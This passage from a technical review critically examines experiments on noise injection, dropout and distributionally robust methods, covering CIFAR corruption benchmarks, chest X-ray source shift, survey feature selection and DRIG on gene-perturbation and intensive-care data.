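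The expected number of patterns per patient is $2^{m_0+1}r/(2r-1)$. The paper states that this is less than $2^{m_0+1}$, but it is greater, because $r/(2r-1)$ exceeds 1 whenever $r$ is between ½ and 1. With the experiment's settings, $m_0=5$ and $r=0.6$, the expected number is 192, which exceeds the paper's bound of 64 but is still negligible compared with $10^{30}$. The amount of computation varies greatly between processors. Its variance is infinite for any $r$ up to 3/4, and the estimate is unbiased only if the rare long runs are allowed to finish.

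### Sixty seconds against gradient descent

The comparison with stochastic gradient descent uses the example with 50 patients and 100 covariates. Because this is linear regression, the exact dropout solution can be computed and used as the target. Blanchet and colleagues gave both methods 60 seconds on a machine with 20 processor cores, repeated the experiment 1,000 times and varied the number of parallel multilevel runs from 400 to 2,400. The multilevel method came closer to the target than stochastic gradient descent once it had about 1,000 parallel runs, and it stopped improving after about 2,000. The ordering was the same with time limits of 120 and 180 seconds.

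Gradient descent was not a weak opponent. In 20 tuning runs with its best step size, the largest error in any coefficient averaged 0.03, when the coefficients themselves had an average size of 0.70. A step size ten times larger gave 0.08 and one ten times smaller gave 0.67. The simple approximation with a fixed number of patterns did much worse:

| Patterns per patient | Largest coefficient error after 60 seconds |
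|---|---|
| 32 | 0.74 |
| 1,024 | 0.13 |
| 32,768 | 0.74 |

With 32 patterns the objective itself is inaccurate, and with 32,768 the computer completes too few steps.

These results are based on elapsed time, which gives a method that spreads its work over 1,000 or more runs an advantage it would not have if total operations were counted. They also measure only the distance to the dropout solution, and getting closer to that solution does not necessarily improve predictions.

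### A test with a gap between the classes

Li and colleagues tested martingale DRO on synthetic data in which the test population differed from the training population. They drew points from a two-dimensional standard normal distribution and labelled each one by whether it lay inside or outside a circle of radius 1.41. They removed every training point between 0.88 and 2.26 from the centre, which left an empty ring between the classes. The test data had a narrower empty ring, from 1.18 to 1.70. The classifier was a small neural network with hidden layers of 4, 3 and 2 units.

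The comparison included ordinary training and the adversarial training of Sinha and colleagues. Ordinary training put the boundary too close to the inner class, while adversarial training pushed it outwards into the outer class. The boundary from martingale DRO lay between these two and left wider margins. Li and colleagues plot the boundaries but do not report error rates, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

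The method they ran is also some distance from noise injection. For neural networks they fix the price $\lambda$ of movement and, assuming the loss is smooth enough, reduce the problem to

$$\min_\beta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \max_{\|\Delta_i\|_M\le\varepsilon}\big[\ell(x_i+\Delta_i,y_i,\beta)-\lambda\|\Delta_i\|_M^2\big].$$

The experiment deliberately moves each point once, by a distance of at most $\varepsilon$. No random noise remains, and $\varepsilon=0$ gives ordinary training instead of the ridge penalty. The experiment therefore tests whether capping an adversary's movements helps, not whether random noise does.

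The test population is also outside the ambiguity set of the original theorem. That set keeps the proportions of the outcomes fixed, but here the outer class makes up 19% of the training population and 32% of the test population. Mean-zero perturbations would also spread each class out, whereas the outer class's average squared distance from the centre falls from 7.1 to 4.9. Since position determines the label in both populations, the change is a covariate shift. The better boundary is evidence that the method can help outside its guarantee, at least on this one design.

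### Choosing a variance or a radius

Li and colleagues leave open how to choose the budget $\rho$ and the permitted bias $\varepsilon$. The idea behind the dropout rule also applies to additive noise and to transport balls, but the results are very different for them. In the ten-covariate design with 1,000 patients, a 90% target requires raising the loss of the true coefficients by about 5.7.

Adding noise of variance $s$ to each covariate raises the expected loss by $10s$, so an increase of about 5.7 requires $s = 0.57$. The noise then has a standard deviation of 0.76, compared with 1 for the covariates themselves. The unconstrained Wasserstein adversary produces the same increase by moving each patient's vector of ten covariates a root-mean-square distance of only 0.09. As the sample grows, the noise variance should fall as $1/\sqrt n$ and the squared transport budget as $1/n$, because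 the increase in loss from the adversary is first-order in the distance.

A Sinkhorn ball can combine random noise with a limited amount of adversarial distortion. For example, noise of variance 0.29 supplies half of the increase in loss, and an adjusted radius of 0.001 supplies the rest. Other combinations raise the loss by the same amount, so the covering criterion can't be used to choose between them. The modeller has to choose by judging whether the errors at the second hospital could depend on the residuals.

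### When the researcher chooses the shift

The coverage study has no distribution shift, since its training data and new patients come from the same population. Its covariates are independent and Gaussian, and the fitted model is correctly specified. Comparing methods under shift also requires choosing what changes, and that choice can determine which method performs best.

For example, suppose that in the ten-covariate design the second hospital's readings have independent multiplicative errors with mean 1. The table gives the expected squared errors after training on 1,000 exact records.

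| Standard deviation of the error factor | Least squares | Dropout, $\delta=0.09$ | Dropout, $\delta=0.57$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (exact readings) | 101.0 | 100.9 | 103.5 |
| 0.25 | 101.7 | 101.5 | 103.6 |
| 0.52 | 104.0 | 103.4 | 104.0 |
| 1.16 (worst case for $\delta=0.57$) | 115.8 | 113.1 | 106.2 |

Heavy dropout's ranking in a simulation depends on the noise level the researcher chooses. It is by far the best method at the noise level in the last row, but the worst when errors are 25%. It overtakes least squares only when the typical error exceeds about half of the reading, and few hospitals would keep a monitor that inaccurate.

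Other simulation choices are harder to see in a table. Simulating independent errors doesn't test what happens when one analyser corrupts ten values together, and simulating errors that average to zero doesn't test the effect of a monitor that reads high. If the researcher tunes $\delta$ to the simulated error, the method uses information that would be unavailable at a new hospital. Simulations can still check an approximation, as the coverage study does, or trace a failure to a particular assumption, but finding out which row of the table applies to the second hospital requires measuring some of its patients twice.

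## Experiments on corrupted images and on populations that differ

Noise can improve a model's performance on shifted data simply by reducing overfitting, which an ordinary penalty on the coefficients might do equally well. The min-max theorems lead to more specific predictions. Noise should protect against shifts that resemble it, may not help against others and, with enough data, should reduce accuracy somewhat when the data do not shift. In linear regression, a ridge penalty of the right strength should do exactly as well as additive noise. To test these predictions, researchers need to know how the test data differ from the training data and to compare noise with an equally tuned penalty. None of the experiments below meets both requirements, though some come closer than others.

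### Images corrupted on purpose

CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C are standard tests of robustness to image corruption. They apply fifteen kinds of corruption, each at five levels of severity, to the test images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have 10 and 100 classes of object. Three of the corruptions are random noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse). The other twelve are blurs, weather effects such as snow and fog, and digital changes such as low contrast. The labels stay the same, so a researcher who trains on the clean images knows exactly what has changed.

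Hu, Mukherjee and Paschalidis (2025), in *DRO-Augment Framework*, trained the same network architecture on clean images with each of three augmentation methods. Mixup blends pairs of images and their labels, so it is not noise injection. AugMix combines operations such as translation and contrast adjustment. NoisyMix (2022) blends images inside the network, injects noise and penalises predictions that change under small perturbations.

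Hu and colleagues then repeated each run with an extra penalty, which made the objective

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell(x_i,y_i,\theta)+\kappa\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big\|\nabla_x\ell(x_i,y_i,\theta)\big\|.$$

Here $\nabla_x$ is the gradient with respect to the image and $\kappa$ sets the strength of the penalty. For small $\kappa$, the objective approximates the worst-case loss when an adversary can move each image by a distance of at most $\kappa$. In the earlier linear regression example, this adversary adds 0.36 to the loss. The gradient penalty accounts for 0.32 of that increase, and mean-zero random noise adds only the remaining 0.04.

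The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10-C images that each network classified correctly, averaged over the five severities.

| Training method | All fifteen corruptions | Impulse noise | Motion blur | Low contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.4 | 56.6 | 79.7 | 77.4 |
| Mixup | 79.7 | 53.2 | 82.0 | 87.2 |
| Mixup and penalty | 81.2 | 56.4 | 83.2 | 84.9 |
| AugMix | 87.1 | 82.0 | 90.5 | 93.8 |
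| AugMix and penalty | 88.2 | 85.3 | 91.1 | 94.4 |
| NoisyMix | 91.2 | 95.1 | 91.4 | 87.0 |
| NoisyMix and penalty | 91.7 | 95.3 | 92.2 | 88.3 |

NoisyMix is 13 percentage points more accurate than AugMix on impulse noise and 1 point more accurate on motion blur, but 7 points less accurate on low contrast. On CIFAR-100-C it is 18 points better on Gaussian noise and 5 points worse on low contrast. Each method is more accurate on changes that resemble its own training perturbations, since NoisyMix adds noise and AugMix adjusts contrast. The min-max account predicts this pattern, but so does the simpler explanation that networks do well on the kinds of images they were trained on.

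NoisyMix differs from AugMix in more than the noise, and an ablation on CIFAR-100-C helps to separate the components. The AugMix operations alone give an accuracy of 61.3%. Adding Mixup and a consistency loss, which penalises different predictions for altered versions of one image, raises this to 67.1%. NoisyMix reaches 71.0%, so about 4 of the 10 points it gains over the AugMix operations alone come from the noise and whatever else distinguishes NoisyMix. A gain of 20 points on each of the three noise corruptions, and none on the other twelve, would raise the average by those 4 points.

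The same ablation weakens the case for the gradient penalty. Hu and colleagues describe AugMix as including the consistency loss, but AugMix's accuracy in their main comparison, 61.3%, matches the ablation result without that loss. With the loss, its accuracy is 63.9%, higher than the 62.8% they report for AugMix with the penalty.

Across both collections, the penalty adds 1.1 points on average, but only about 0.5 when added to NoisyMix. Hu and colleagues report the largest gains on noise and blur, typically 2 to 5 points. In some cases the penalty lowered accuracy. With Mixup, accuracy on low contrast fell by 2.3 points on CIFAR-10-C, and accuracy on the most severe Gaussian noise in CIFAR-100-C fell from 11.7% to 10.0%. Hu and colleagues give no measure of spread between training runs for the corruption scores, so it is hard to tell whether a gain of half a point is real. Accuracy on the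 clean CIFAR-10 images also moved by about half a point in both directions.

Average scores on these collections also favour methods that help with noise. At the highest severity, the ordinarily trained network classifies 91% of brightened CIFAR-10 images correctly but only 25% of those with Gaussian noise, so noise leaves far more room for improvement. Hu and colleagues point out that corruptions at the same nominal severity differ greatly in difficulty, and propose a version of the benchmark with levels adjusted to make each corruption about equally hard for a standard network.

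These experiments meet the first condition for a test, because the corruptions are known and three of them resemble injected noise. They do not meet the second, because no run uses plain Gaussian noise as the only augmentation. Without such a run, the comparison cannot show whether a tuned gradient penalty would match the noise. The penalty alone raises accuracy on CIFAR-100-C by just 1.3 percentage points, from 47.9% to 49.2%.

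### Adversarial changes

An adversarial attack changes each pixel slightly, in the direction that raises the loss. Training with random noise should be a weak defence, because little of the noise points in the most damaging direction, as with isotropic noise in linear regression. For a linear classifier with weights of equal magnitude on the 784 pixels of a small greyscale image, an attack moves the score about 28 times as far as random changes of the same size.

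Hu and colleagues attacked networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing). Each attack took 20 small steps and could change a pixel by at most 4, 8 or 16 of its 255 brightness levels. On Fashion-MNIST with a limit of 8 levels, accuracy was 9% after ordinary training, 18% with Mixup, 25% with AugMix and 29% with NoisyMix. Adding the penalty raised the accuracy of each augmentation method by about 5 points, but even NoisyMix with the penalty misclassified two thirds of the attacked images.

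The penalty thus helped more against attacks than against natural corruptions. One would expect this from a penalty that approximates an adversary's worst case, although the two comparisons used different images. The ablation shows more clearly that the two kinds of robustness can conflict. Adding Mixup to a network that already had the AugMix operations, the consistency loss and the penalty raised accuracy on CIFAR-100-C from 65.1% to 67.6%, but lowered it on attacked Fashion-MNIST images from 44.6% to 21.8%. Hu and colleagues nevertheless describe the full combination as improving both kinds of robustness.

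The penalty's average gain of 7 points on MNIST is weak evidence of robustness to attacks. The ordinarily trained network scored 9.74% at all three attack strengths, which is also the share of eights among the MNIST test images, so the network may have classified every image as an eight. A successful attack would have pushed the eights into other classes as well, so a constant answer suggests a fault in the evaluation. NoisyMix scored 73.8% under the weakest attack and 70.9% when the limit was four times as large, which also suggests that something other than the attack caused most of the errors.

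Hu and colleagues also prove a bound on the worst-case loss for sparse networks with the activation $\max(0,x)^2$, but the network in their experiments has a different activation. Li and colleagues tested their relaxed martingale model on neural networks under adversarial conditions too, but they added no random noise in that test or in their synthetic one.

### Chest X-rays from new sources

Mai and Hall studied a naturally occurring shift between sources of chest X-rays. They trained a classifier to distinguish COVID-19 from other pneumonia using 509 images from a single medical network in Spain, then tested it on 97 more images from that network and 849 images from four sources in Germany and the United States. Because they had so few training images, they trained only the final classification part of a neural network pretrained on ordinary photographs.

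Mai and Hall applied four kinds of noise at random to the training images. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the Gaussian noise had a standard deviation of 0.1. Speckle noise multiplied each pixel by a random factor with a standard deviation of 10%. Poisson noise varied more in brighter areas, and salt-and-pepper noise turned 5% of the pixels black or white. Before values are cut off at 0 and 1, Gaussian, speckle and Poisson noise leave a pixel's value unchanged on average, as the theorems require. Salt-and-pepper noise fails this requirement because it can only darken a white pixel. They took the noise levels from common image-processing software, not from measurements at the new sources.

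They also repeated the experiment with three other pairs of training sources, each time testing on the remaining sources. Each cell of the table gives two means over 31 random seeds, the first without noise and the second with it.

| Training sources (COVID-19, other pneumonia) | c-statistic, same sources | c-statistic, new sources | Accuracy, new sources | Share of COVID-19 cases recognised, new sources |
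|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, Spain | 0.886 → 0.858 | 0.827 → 0.879 | 0.714 → 0.792 | 0.825 → 0.837 |
| Germany, US | 0.925 → 0.905 | 0.747 → 0.774 | 0.726 → 0.723 | 0.120 → 0.121 |
| Germany, Spain | 0.999 → 0.971 | 0.721 → 0.768 | 0.694 → 0.688 | 0.268 → 0.188 |
| Spain, US | 0.895 → 0.790 | 0.661 → 0.713 | 0.685 → 0.710 | 0.455 → 0.452 |

In all four designs, noise improves the ranking of patients from new sources and worsens it for patients from the training sources. A min-max theorem would suggest such a trade-off, but heavier regularisation of any kind could also produce it.

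The other measures are less favourable. In the first design, 73% of the images from new sources show other pneumonia, so a classifier that always gave that answer would be 73% accurate. Ordinary training does slightly worse than this and noise training does better. But when the COVID-19 images come from Germany and the others from the United States, the classifiers trained with and without noise both label nearly every new image as other pneumonia and miss 88% of the COVID-19 cases. In the design with German and Spanish images, noise makes the problem worse. The new images apparently differ in a way that pushes most predictions towards the same diagnosis. The ambiguity sets for mean-zero noise do not include a systematic shift of this sort.

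Mai and Hall judge the noise mainly by whether it narrows the gap between scores on the old and new sources. This can be misleading, because the gap also depends on the score at the old sources, while only the score at a new hospital matters for its patients. In the first design, the gap in the c-statistic narrows from 0.060 to 0.021, partly because the score on the old sources falls. The gap in recognising COVID-19 widens from 0.046 to 0.112 because recognition at the old sources drops from 0.778 to 0.725, even though recognition at the new sources improves slightly.

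Noise also makes individual training runs less predictable. In the first design, the standard deviation of the c-statistic across seeds rises from 0.018 to 0.033 on new sources, and from 0.010 to 0.042 on old ones. A hospital would normally use one trained model, not the average of 31. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen noise-trained model beats a randomly chosen ordinary one about 92% of the time on new sources and 26% of the time on old ones. The spread across seeds leaves out the uncertainty from testing on a limited number of patients. With 97 images, this uncertainty alone gives the c-statistic a standard error of about 0.03, as large as the drop on the old sources, although part of this error cancels when two models are tested on the same images.

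A plausible explanation for the improvement, even without noisier images, is that injected noise hides fine details that identify an image's source, such as traces of a scanner's processing. In every design, each training source supplies only one of the two diagnoses, so a classifier can score well by recognising where an image came from. The c-statistic of 0.999 for German COVID-19 cases and Spanish pneumonia cases suggests that this happened. Mai and Hall also suspect such shortcuts, and conclude that noise may not be enough when the training sources are very dissimilar.

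The study shows that noise helped one classifier rank patients from new sources, but it does not test the min-max account. It does not establish that the new images were noisier than the old ones, or compare noise injection with a tuned penalty on the weights. Measuring the noise in each source would allow a sharper test because, if the account is correct, noise injection should help most where the images are noisiest.

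### Survey features for several populations

The feature-selection method of Swaroop and colleagues uses noise only to rank the features and trains the final models on clean data. They applied it to the 2018 American Community Survey, selecting 7 of 18 features to predict household income in California, Florida and New York. A separate random forest then made the predictions for each state. The table gives mean squared errors over five seeds, apparently on a scale where always predicting the average would score about 1.

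| Selection method | California | Florida | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-based | 0.016 | 0.017 | 0.040 |
| Lasso, group-robust | 0.260 | 0.318 | 0.226 |
| Lasso | 0.604 | 0.628 | 0.668 |
| Boosted trees | 1.022 | 1.098 | 1.022 |
| Boosted trees, group-robust | 1.063 | 1.092 | 1.058 |

These differences are suspiciously large. With noise-based selection, the seven features explain 97% to 98% of the variation in household income, which is hard to believe unless one of them is nearly a copy of the outcome, as family income would be. If so, the comparison mostly shows which methods kept that feature. Boosted trees usually find such a feature easily, so their selection of seven features with almost no predictive value is also strange.

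The second dataset, from the US census, records whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Swaroop and colleagues treated women and men as two populations and selected 5 of 44 features. Noise-based selection gave an accuracy of 91.8% for women and 78.6% for men, compared with 88.6% to 90.4% for women and 69.9% to 72.0% for men with the other methods. In the full dataset, about 89% of the women and 70% of the men earn less than the threshold, so the other methods did little better than always predicting the lower income. The clearest gain was for men, who were harder to predict. For women, ordinary boosted trees had a slightly lower log-likelihood loss than noise-based selection, 0.28 compared with 0.30.

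Noise-based selection failed in one of the paper's simulations, where three populations depended on a total of ten out of 50 features and the methods could select ten. Ordinary lasso reduced the mean squared error to about 0.004 in every population. Noise-based selection did the same in two populations but left an error of 0.127 in the third, no better than when it could select only five features. Swaroop and colleagues suggest that this population had the weakest signals.

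None of these experiments tests robustness to an unseen population, because each final model trains and predicts within the same state or sex.

### Cells with altered genes

Shen and colleagues tested DRIG on data from earlier experiments in which biologists used CRISPR to alter the activity of one gene at a time in human cells and recorded the activity of the others. Shen and colleagues kept the ten most active genes and predicted one of them from the other nine. The training data contained 11,485 unaltered cells and ten further environments of 100 to 500 cells, each with one of the ten genes altered. In the test environments, the altered gene was outside the ten, so the models had no data on the variable that caused the shift.

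This design is close to the theorem's setting. The disturbance acts before the outcome and spreads through the other genes, as DRIG assumes. One training environment alters the outcome gene itself, which DRIG's guarantee allows.

Shen and colleagues chose the 50 test environments, out of several hundred, in which least squares on the unaltered cells had the largest errors. In those 50, DRIG's worst error fell as its parameter $\gamma$ increased and levelled off once $\gamma$ exceeded about 5. Anchor regression followed the same pattern, but its worst-case errors were larger. This gap suggests that the alterations also changed the variances, since anchor regression uses only differences in means. Group DRO did worse than both methods when their regularisation was positive.

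Selecting the environments by the errors of least squares puts that method at a disadvantage, because some of its errors will be large by chance. The 50 chosen environments also exclude the mild shifts in which DRIG can do worse than least squares, so the results do not show this drawback of robustness. The selection has less effect on the comparison between DRIG and anchor regression, because it did not use either method's errors.

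Shen and colleagues also pooled the 50 environments and let some methods use a few labelled cells from the pool. Two adaptive versions of DRIG did better than every method that used only the training data. The more flexible version also beat least squares fitted to the labelled cells, but this advantage shrank as the number of labelled cells grew. There is less need to guard against a worst case when many labelled cells from the new population are available.

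This study comes closest of those here to testing the min-max account, because the theory predicts both that the worst error falls with $\gamma$ and that DRIG beats anchor regression when variances change. One can also check the guarantee directly by comparing the second moments of the ten genes in each test environment with those the ambiguity set allows. Wherever they fall inside the set, the test error should not exceed DRIG's training objective, apart from sampling error. However, the study does not include ridge regression in its comparison, so some of the improvement might come from shrinkage alone.

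### Intensive care patients in another hospital

The second dataset in the DRIG study resembles the two-hospital example. The task was to predict a patient's average heart rate between 48 and 72 hours after admission to intensive care, using 31 measurements and patient characteristics. The training data were 784 observations from hospitals in four regions of the United States, with each region as an environment. The test data were 67 observations from a Boston hospital not used in training.

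DRIG had a lower mean squared error than anchor regression and group DRO, neither of which improved on ordinary least squares with the pooled data. It also had smaller errors for the patients who were hardest to predict. But no region had the least noise in every direction, so the basic version of DRIG's guarantee does not apply. How Boston differed from the training regions is also unknown. Its patients may have been sicker or treated differently, its instruments may have been noisier, or there may have been a combination of these differences. DRIG, ridge regression and reweighting would suit different cases.

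The evidence is also limited by its small sample. If the prediction errors are roughly normal, a mean squared error estimated from 67 patients has a standard error of about 17%. Comparing two methods on the same patients is more precise, but there is still only one test hospital. The min-max problem limits the worst average error across hospitals, not the largest error among one hospital's patients.
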